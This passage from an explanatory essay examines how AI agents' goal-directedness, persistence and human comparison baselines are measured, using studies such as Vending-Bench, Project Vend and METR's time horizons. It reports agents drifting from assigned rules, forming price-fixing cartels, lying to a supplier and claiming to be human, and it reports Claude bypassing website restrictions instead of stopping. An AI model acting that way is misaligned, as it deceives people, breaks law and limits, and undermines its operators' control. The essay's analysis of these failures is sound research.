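| Able agent that gives up early | Lower for the assigned goal, perhaps high for another | Low |
| Agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal | Maximum for the wrong goal | Usually low for the assigned goal |

A thermostat that always turns the heating on and off at the right time is perfectly predictable from its goal, and it fully uses its one ability. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". Neither MEG nor GD measures how complicated a goal is or how many ways a system has of reaching it, so a very simple machine can get a high score.

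*InnovatorBench* (2025), which tests agents on AI research, includes a real example of an able but impatient agent. A training run needed about 10 hours, and the agent knew it had about 21 hours left. GD suits this kind of failure because it compares what the agent did with what it could have done. MEG is less conclusive, because the goal "finish with as little work as possible" may predict an impatient agent's behaviour very accurately.

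Persistence doesn't prove goal-directedness, though. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of users' reports of agent failures, about 4.5% of the reports involved an agent that stopped too early, and 15.4% involved one that kept running without making progress. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) also found that agents often continue with a task when they lack a tool they need to complete it. A sensible bookkeeper who couldn't open the bank's website would tell the owner. An agent that did the same would get no credit under GD unless the tester counted a correct refusal as a good result. If no behaviour can do better than random, the formula divides zero by zero.

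An agent that pursues the wrong goal is the most important case for safety. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has two options each month and always picks the one that makes the checks pass. In 90% of months, that option also makes the books correct. Its MEG per decision is 0.69 for passing the checks and 0.37 for correct books, so a tester who measures both can see which goal fits better. But if the two goals require the same choice in every month of the test, both scores are 0.69, and the tester would have to create a month in which the goals conflict to tell them apart.

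GD measures progress only towards the goal in the instructions, so a low score could mean that the agent is making little effort or that it is pursuing a different goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish promptly, which could conflict with measuring a block many times.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

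Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Every measure compares a system with a formal model of an agent, its goal and its environment.
2. In general, we can't specify a goal precisely enough to distinguish it from slightly different goals that fit the same behaviour.
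3. The formal models make assumptions that fail in realistic settings.
4. Looking inside a system doesn't reveal its goal either.
5. If a goal is just a useful way to explain behaviour, as Dennett's approach suggests, several different goals can be equally valid explanations.

They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and not an underlying property of the system.

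The premise about specifying goals is the strongest. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The problem is worse for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we have a good idea of what animals want, such as to feed or flee, and can use this to infer what they believe. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs.

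The best reply is that a tester can distinguish goals by changing the situation. If the mouse ignores a different piece of cheese, it probably wanted the original one. Such tests can never rule out every possible goal, but an employer only needs to know whether the agent is trying to make the books correct or just to pass the checks, and can test that directly.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the formal models are too simple, using the example of two mice that can see each other while looking for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, which MEG's single-agent model doesn't cover. Methods from game theory can, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of decisions grows. This seriously limits MEG for agents that work with people or other agents. It matters less for a bookkeeping agent that works alone. It also matters less for GD, which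 needs only the results of attempts, provided the tester can still split the task into subtasks.

They also describe cases in which a mouse can't affect the result, for example because there is no cheese, so random behaviour is as good as any other. MEG gives such a mouse a score of 0. This seems reasonable if the score measures evidence, because the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it wants cheese.

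Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways, and that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. For instance, a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese.

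This experiment doesn't show that probes always fail. It compared the weights of many separate networks, while Arghal and colleagues read one model's activations during a task and could roughly locate the goal square. Their probe showed what the model represented about the grid, but not that the model was trying to reach the square. The premise is still too strong as a general rule, though no probe discussed here has identified a goal on its own.

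Philosophers disagree about what follows from Dennett's intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues, in effect, that needing to treat a system as an agent in order to explain it is good evidence that it is one. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, avoid relying on an observer by grounding goals in how a living system maintains itself. It isn't clear that a bookkeeping agent would have any goals on their account, even if it did its job well.

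An employer or regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because testers who agree on the goal, the task and the scoring method can get the same result whatever they think about Dennett. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if people state their assumptions clearly. Their argument does rule out treating a goal-directedness score of 0.9 as a general fact about an agent, without specifying the goal and the test.

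### Comparing an agent's score with a person's

None of these measures has an agreed human reference value. The experiments described here tested AI models or simulated behaviour and didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows whether a typical bookkeeper would score 70% or 98% on the block tasks. A score of 100% isn't the human standard either, because people also balance their work against other goals, such as saving energy.

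Psychologists have ways to measure persistence in people. In one kind of test, people must complete larger and larger tasks to earn the same reward. In another, they try to make words from sets of letters, some of which have no solution. Everitt and colleagues used similar ideas to check their own scores. They recorded how many times a model measured a block and whether it rebuilt a tower that had fallen. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, so a high count could reflect a fault instead of determination. The same count might therefore mean different things for a person and a model.

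A tester could get a human reference value by giving people the same subtasks and whole tasks as an agent. Even then, equal goal-directedness wouldn't mean equally good work. Suppose an agent finds 95% of the errors in a set of accounts when this is its only job, but 76% when it also has to close the month's books. A human bookkeeper finds 80% and 72% under the same two conditions. If random choices would find no errors, the agent's goal-directedness score is 80% (76/95) and the bookkeeper's is 90% (72/80), although the agent finds more errors in both conditions.

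The person uses their abilities more fully, but the agent still finds more errors. An employer could use the agent's lower score to improve its work, perhaps by making the search for errors a separate job. But a rule requiring agents to be as goal-directed as people would exclude this agent and allow one that used its abilities fully but found half as many errors.

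## Keeping to a goal over days and months

An agent is persistent if it still serves its assigned goal, within the limits that came with it, after many steps, interruptions and temptations.

An agent can run for a long time without persisting at its goal, like the one that waited 81 turns for a colleague's reply. Persisting can also require a change of course, as when a bookkeeper has to adapt to a new tax rate.

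When an agent changes what it is doing, it can be hard to tell whether it is adapting sensibly or has lost its goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this an open problem. A military agent may rightly change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but it may also start acting on a misreading of its orders. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether an agent has kept its goal, but none is standard yet.

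### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift occurs when the goal an agent's behaviour serves changes over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. An agent managed the fund's shares, with each step representing three months. Its instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The researchers set up the market so that the two goals required holding different shares.

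In some runs, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal but contained no instruction to switch. For example, an agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds were earning more. In other runs, the agent had instructions to pursue the competing goal temporarily, such as making money until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal.

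The main drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal in a normal run, minus the share in a test run. If an agent puts 80% into low-emission companies normally but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. A separate score covers inaction, such as failing to sell polluting companies after the temporary phase ends. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random settings.

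All four models drifted, but how much depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9 after 30 steps of pressure, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions also told the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions. The high scores may not show a loss of the goal at all. A human fund manager who kept receiving emails from investors about emissions might reasonably conclude that their wishes had changed.

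Returning to the original goal after a temporary one was harder, even with the stronger wording. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 steps. However, it sometimes failed to sell a few old shares.

Most of the drift went away when Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with equally long meaningless text, so the length of the history didn't seem to be the main cause. They suggest that models tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

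Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-step test in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved it further away. Across all the takeover tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the assigned goal. Similarly, when a supplier replaces the model inside a bookkeeping agent, the new model might treat the old one's mistakes as precedents.

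An agent can also start to drift after its employer has stopped checking its work. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow throughout. In one experiment, the rule was to put speed ahead of an extra security check, but the code contained comments in favour of the check. An AI judge found that GPT-5 mini deliberately broke the rule in none of its ten runs at the start, but in all ten by step 9.

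GPT-5 mini rarely drifted in the opposite direction, from security to speed. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that conflict with values they hold strongly. An employer might sometimes prefer the agent's choice, but anyone who can edit the code could exploit this tendency to override the employer's instructions. Such drift is also hard to catch as it happens because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it develops gradually from actions that each seem plausible.

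### A year with a simulated vending machine

The drift experiments lasted a few dozen steps and were designed to put pressure on the agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much longer and more ordinary job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs.

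Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person with no previous knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. The comparison is rough, because the person covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average.

Many of the failures began with the same small mistake. The agent received an email giving a delivery date, assumed on that morning that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to stock them. A person would probably have checked again later in the day, but the agents often reacted in ways that ruined the run:

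- Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.
- o3-mini began typing out its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was almost out of money when it still had about half its starting balance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake and accused a supplier of keeping its money. It sent legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

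A full memory doesn't explain these failures well. The agents could save notes, and Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its working memory filled up. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, later made the job longer and less predictable in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late and customers may demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

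Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged about $8,000. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices. Weaker models can still fail through poor judgement. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the details of its order, then found that the supplier had gone out of business.

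Even the best agents could earn much more. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's final balance. This figure is a calculation, not the result of a person running the machine for a year.

A high balance also doesn't show that an agent stayed within reasonable limits. In a version of Vending-Bench where several agents compete, Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Under the Vending-Bench 2 instructions, only the bank balance counts, so an agent that fixed prices would still be serving its stated goal, even though a real owner would expect it to obey competition law without being told.

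### Shops with real customers

Real customers can cause problems that testers did not build into a simulation. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

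A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that the agent still made legal mistakes and people could still manipulate it. Because both the models and the tools changed, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement.

A similar shop at *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse in December 2025. The agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that can run a shop for ordinary customers may still fail when people try to persuade it to abandon its goal.

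The longest of these experiments is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 10 April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and two human employees to manage. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and planned the employees' shifts.

Luna kept the shop going, but not very well. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), drawing on reporting by *The New York Times*, describes Luna's trouble remembering things and sticking to decisions. Mistakes in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, and they ended up on sale in the shop. An early report put the losses at about $13,000, and in September a visitor found the shop without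 customers and still losing money fast.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was more positive about the café's first two weeks. But an AI-run café may attract curious customers regardless of how well the agent manages it, so early sales are weak evidence of how the café would do after a year.

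### When an agent should have stopped

Persistence, in the sense of not giving up, can be a fault. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

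Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes Anthropic as saying that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the company still suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some seem to have been simple mistakes, as when a model submitted a form because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. But Anthropic had found "recklessness" in some earlier, more serious incidents, meaning that Claude was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

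An agent that behaves this way keeps pursuing its goal but ignores the limits on how it may do so. A bookkeeper who worked this way might log in to the bank with a colleague's password. The agent might even score high on a formal measure of goal-directedness, because it uses its abilities so fully.

An agent can also hold on to a goal for too long. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, perhaps because they didn't detect the change.

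Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist goal drift may also be harder to correct. For example, a shop owner wants an agent to ignore a supplier's persuasive email but obey a new instruction from the owner. A test that only rewards agents for sticking to their original goal would favour one that ignores both.

### Why one long run is weak evidence

Even a year of successful work by one agent wouldn't show that it is reliable. An agent that fails in one year out of five has an 80% chance of getting through any given year. Five runs, as in Vending-Bench 2, give more evidence, but even if all five succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure.

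Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find unusual actions, but nobody can repeat a year-long trial in a real shop that often.

Human help makes an agent's results in real jobs even harder to interpret. Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). When Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. In Stockholm, the café's staff stopped Mona from cooking the eggs. Such help may be sensible protection for the workers and the business, but it means the results don't come from the agent alone.

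Charging AI agents for human help could make that help easier to count. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in company offices, run by agents that could ask people for help with ordering and physical tasks for a fee. The fees should leave a record of the help an agent requested, but not of free help, such as a customer pointing out a mistake.

None of these real shops had a matching shop run by a person, so it is also hard to tell how much of a loss was the agent's fault. Andon Market's rent alone is $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's starting money. A competent person might also have lost money there, especially if candle and book sales had to cover the rent and two employees' wages.

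Better records would make long runs easier to compare:

| What to record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The original instructions and every later change to them | Whether the agent drifted or followed a new instruction |
| The model and scaffold, with the date of any replacement | Which system did the work |
| Every time a person helped, what they did and how long it took | How much the agent did alone |
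| Every run started, including abandoned ones | Whether a successful run was typical |
| Bank statements, stock counts and broken rules, checked by someone else | Whether the agent met its goal within its limits |
| The same information for a person with the same budget, tools and help | Whether a person would have done better |

Detailed records could also make up for some of the missing repetitions. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, describes turning the operating histories of real businesses into repeatable tests. For example, a tester could recreate Andon Market's emails, stock and bank balance from the day before a scheduling mistake, then have 100 copies of an agent plan the next week's shifts to see how often the agent makes that mistake. The test wouldn't show how the following months would have gone, because the tester would have to guess how customers and employees would have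 reacted to each new schedule.

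## Which human, under what conditions

If Andon Labs had opened a second shop next to Luna's and put a person in charge, the comparison would have depended on whom it hired. An experienced shopkeeper might have made a profit, while a student with a summer job might have lost money. Andon Labs would also have had to decide how many hours the manager could work, whether they could use AI, and who would check their decisions. A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people under specified conditions.

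Suppose an owner hides 100 errors in a set of accounts, and an imaginary agent finds 84 of them at a cost of $40. The owner then gives the same accounts to several people:

| Who checks the accounts | Errors found | Does the agent do better? |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker with no training in bookkeeping | 35 | Yes |
| A freelance bookkeeper with two hours | 60 | Yes |
| The same freelancer with two days | 78 | Yes |
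| The company's own bookkeeper, who knows its suppliers, with two days | 90 | No |
| The freelancer with two days and the agent as an assistant | 93 | No |
| The company's bookkeeper, followed by an outside accountant | 97 | No |

The agent's supplier could truthfully advertise that it beats a professional, even though it is worse than the person it would replace. If the agent and the bookkeeper are given equal budgets, the result depends on the size of the budget. One run of the agent costs $40, which at $60 an hour buys 40 minutes of a bookkeeper's time. That is too little time to check the files, so the agent wins easily. But two days of the company's bookkeeper cost $960, enough to run the agent 24 times. If the agent misses the same 16 errors every time, it still finds only 84, fewer than the bookkeeper.

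### The people METR timed

The time horizon depends on who the human testers are. METR's testers have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, METR recorded testers' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than other testers. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a highly educated professional about two hours when they are new to the project and in a hurry.

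The testers' bonuses and strong backgrounds shorten the times, but their unfamiliarity with the project lengthens them. METR expects unfamiliarity to have the larger effect, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need for similar work in their own job.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR tested the effect of familiarity on problems from its own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One problem, which only required adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. Three AI models failed it in every one of about 30 runs.

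The models' success rates on these problems were roughly what METR would have predicted from the contractors' times, and worse than it would have predicted from the maintainers' times. However, the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the software tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The comparison covered only a handful of problems and the models are now old, but an agent that matches a newcomer's speed can evidently have quite different weaknesses.

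Leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found. Only 286 of about 460 human attempts at the HCAST tasks counted towards METR's task lengths, mostly because the others had failed. METR would need many more attempts to measure how people's success changes with time. It also thought many of the failures had little to do with the difficulty of the task. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up because the payment scheme made it worthwhile to abandon a hard task and start another. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, recruited people through professional networks and also based its new human times only on correct attempts, which were 495 out of 733.

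METR also calculated a time horizon for its own testers. Their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes on the same tasks. METR considers the human figure artificially low and warns against comparing the two directly. That seems right, given how many testers had a financial reason to quit, but taken literally, the figures would mean that AI overtook METR's professionals that spring.

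Conditions also varied within METR's collection. People attempting HCAST tasks couldn't use AI tools, but those attempting the seven machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench could. The RE-Bench testers had eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. An agent therefore passed an eight-hour RE-Bench task by matching that average, while on HCAST it had to reach a target fixed in advance.

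### Choosing and reporting the sample

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that claims about "human level" depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled. They cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found widespread problems: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

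Small samples can make a comparison almost meaningless. Suppose five bookkeepers average 80 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of all bookkeepers runs from about 61 to 99, which includes both an agent that scores 70 and one that scores 90. If 100 bookkeepers had the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from about 77 to 83, and the tester could say that the first agent was worse than average and the second was better.

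A large sample doesn't settle what "human" means. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested 517 people recruited online, with 20 attempts at each problem. Some of them seemed to make little effort, so the researchers defined human performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem, which they reasonably intended to represent an average person who was paying attention. With pass-or-fail scoring, five successes in 20 attempts would be enough for a problem to count as one that humans solve. The resulting "human" is also a composite that could outscore every real participant, because different people may do well on different problems.

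Access to AI tools changes what a human baseline measures. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each task, which was to build an AI agent for a simulated business customer. They had a flexible four-hour limit and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system in the comparison used the same model on its own, so the test mostly measured what a person adds to the model. The AI system did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either person. The better of two people is a fairly demanding standard, since that person would on average be at about the 67th percentile of their group. The AI system's score was also an average of three successful builds, excluding any failures.

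Some of these problems would matter less if testers reported what they did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. The developers supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

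### How often people make mistakes

Requiring an agent to be as reliable as a person assumes that somebody knows how reliable people are. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have tried to find out using human reliability analysis. They divide a job into actions and estimate the probability that a person will get each one wrong. They usually start with a standard error rate for that type of action and adjust it for conditions such as training, time pressure and the quality of the written procedures.

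*Flight safety assessment based on a modified human error risk quantification approach* applies this to an aircraft's approach to landing, with the formula:

Error probability = standard rate × 10^(0.25 × sum of adjustments)

For one step, the calculation uses a standard error rate of 0.03, and the adjustments add up to −2.4 because conditions are good. The result is 0.03 × 10^(−0.6) = 0.0075, or one error in about 133 attempts. The accompanying text instead gives the standard rate as 0.0005, which would make the result about 0.00013, or one error in about 8,000 attempts. The estimate depends heavily on picking the right standard rate from a table.

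Other estimates of human error vary just as widely. In *Quantitative Study on Human Error in Emergency Activities*, which covers leaks of hazardous chemicals on roads, error probabilities range from 0.33% for tasks such as reporting the accident to 3.27% for cleaning up the site. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* puts the probability of error at 24% when agencies must jointly issue an emergency advisory under severe time pressure. According to the same study, safety specialists often treat anything above 0.1% as a warning that the work has become unusually hard to manage.

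These figures are estimates from models and expert judgement, not counts of actual mistakes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has compiled data on human error to give its newer methods a firmer basis. Accident statistics are a poor substitute for such data. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* cites an estimate that human error contributes to more than 60% of flight accidents, but this share doesn't measure how often pilots make mistakes, and it has grown partly because mechanical failures have become much rarer.

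If the 0.33% error rate applied to every step of a job, and mistakes were independent, a person would have a 72% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 3.27%, the chance would be under 4%. Yet people finish long jobs, in large part because they notice their mistakes and fix them. If someone corrected nine out of ten of their mistakes, their chance of finishing with none left uncorrected would be 97%. So an agent that makes fewer mistakes than a person could still do worse on a long job if it rarely noticed them.

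Recovery can also go wrong. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* describes a laboratory risk assessment in which the estimated chance of a person responding wrongly to an airflow alarm was about 30 times the chance of the fan failing. Panic or ignorance after exposure to a pathogen can make the consequences much worse.

People's error rates also change during a job. An NRC text on human reliability treats stress, variation in people's performance and dependence between errors as separate topics. Fatigue is one form of physical stress, and a bookkeeper twelve hours into a day at the end of the tax year will probably miss more than in the morning. An agent doesn't get tired, but its accuracy may fall as the material it works with grows, as happened with the long documents that Willette and colleagues tested. A fair comparison on a long job would cover the whole job, including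 the last few hours of the person's day.

### Comparing two supervised systems

Employers rarely depend on one person never making a mistake. A bookkeeper's bank reconciliation exposes some errors, an accountant reviews the year's figures, and a manager may have to approve large payments. If an employer would check an agent's work in similar ways, it makes more sense to compare the agent and the person with those checks in place than to compare them unsupervised.

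The same check can help one system much more than another. In the accounts example, the bookkeeper missed ten errors and the outside accountant found seven of them, bringing the total found to 97. If the accountant reviewed the agent's work instead and again found 70% of the missed errors, the total would be about 95, and the agent's disadvantage would shrink from six errors to two. But the accountant might find a smaller share, either because the errors the agent missed look more plausible or because the accountant trusts the agent too much. If the accountant found only 40% of the missed errors, the total would be about 90, and the disadvantage would grow to seven.

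A comparison based only on the agent's running costs also leaves out the time people spend checking its work. METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution to one of their software problems. An agent might solve half of a set of five-minute problems, leaving a maintainer to review every attempt and solve the rest. At 3.5 minutes per review, the maintainer would spend an average of six minutes per problem, a minute more than without the agent. Easy problems are usually quicker to review, so the real loss might be smaller or disappear. If each problem took the maintainer two hours, the same agent would save nearly an hour per problem.

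### Percentiles of skilled adults

One way to make "human level" more precise is to say what share of people a system has to beat. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, do this for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term for AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, propose five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
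|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rates generality separately from performance, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess without being generally intelligent. Its performance percentiles include only adults who have the skill in question. For example, a tester would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

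The choice of comparison group has a large effect on an agent's ranking. Suppose that 5% of adults can keep books, and that an agent does better than a fifth of them and better than everyone who can't. The agent is then at the 20th percentile of adults who can keep books, well short of Competent, but at the 96th percentile of all adults. A tester also has to decide who counts as skilled. A shop owner who does their own accounts and a chartered accountant can both keep books, and including more people like the shop owner would raise the same agent's percentile.

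Google DeepMind has since proposed a different reference group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). People and AI systems would take the same tests of ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, with the same instructions and the same access to tools. The tester would work out what percentage of the people each system outperforms on each faculty.

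Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the median on all ten faculties as a significant level, at which a system would probably do well in many real situations. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach that level. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share would be larger, though still less than half. A rule that required an agent to match the typical person at everything would therefore set a standard that most people don't meet.

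Romero and colleagues use the whole world's population as the reference group. They rate a task's difficulty as −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who could do it and B is a base estimated from test results. If B is 10, a task that one person in 100 could do has a difficulty of 2, and a task that one person in 1,000 could do has a difficulty of 3. Nobody has given these tests to a sample of all humanity, so they ask language models to extrapolate from groups such as schoolchildren who sat international exams. This puts different tests on one scale, but it wouldn't help an employer much, since a task like closing a company's books would rate as difficult simply because few people have learned how to do it.

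### A profile of mental abilities

Another approach is to list a person's abilities and test AI on each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of intelligence, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are well behind today's leaders, so the pattern of scores across abilities is now more useful than the totals.

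GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Part of this ability is applying a particular person's rules and corrections consistently over time without a reminder. A bookkeeper needs it to follow January's instructions in November. An agent can partly compensate by keeping notes or rereading old messages, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that won't scale to weeks of accumulated context.

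Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system with no long-term memory, like a person with amnesia, could still score 90%. The total also depends on the weights. If memory storage counted for 25% instead of 10%, the same system would score 75%. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

The "well-educated adult" is also more capable than the phrase suggests. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, which many university graduates are not. For example, top marks in two American school exams are enough for the physics part of general knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a top mark often places a student at roughly the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam.

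*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for specifying its reference group. But the review points out that the definition excludes the ability to act autonomously and doesn't state whether answering prompts is enough. So a perfect score wouldn't show whether a system could do a job by itself for a year. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

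### Matching on cost

An employer may care less about whether an agent matches a person than about which does more for the same money. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. But a low price doesn't help if the agent can't do the task, and spending more may not fix that.

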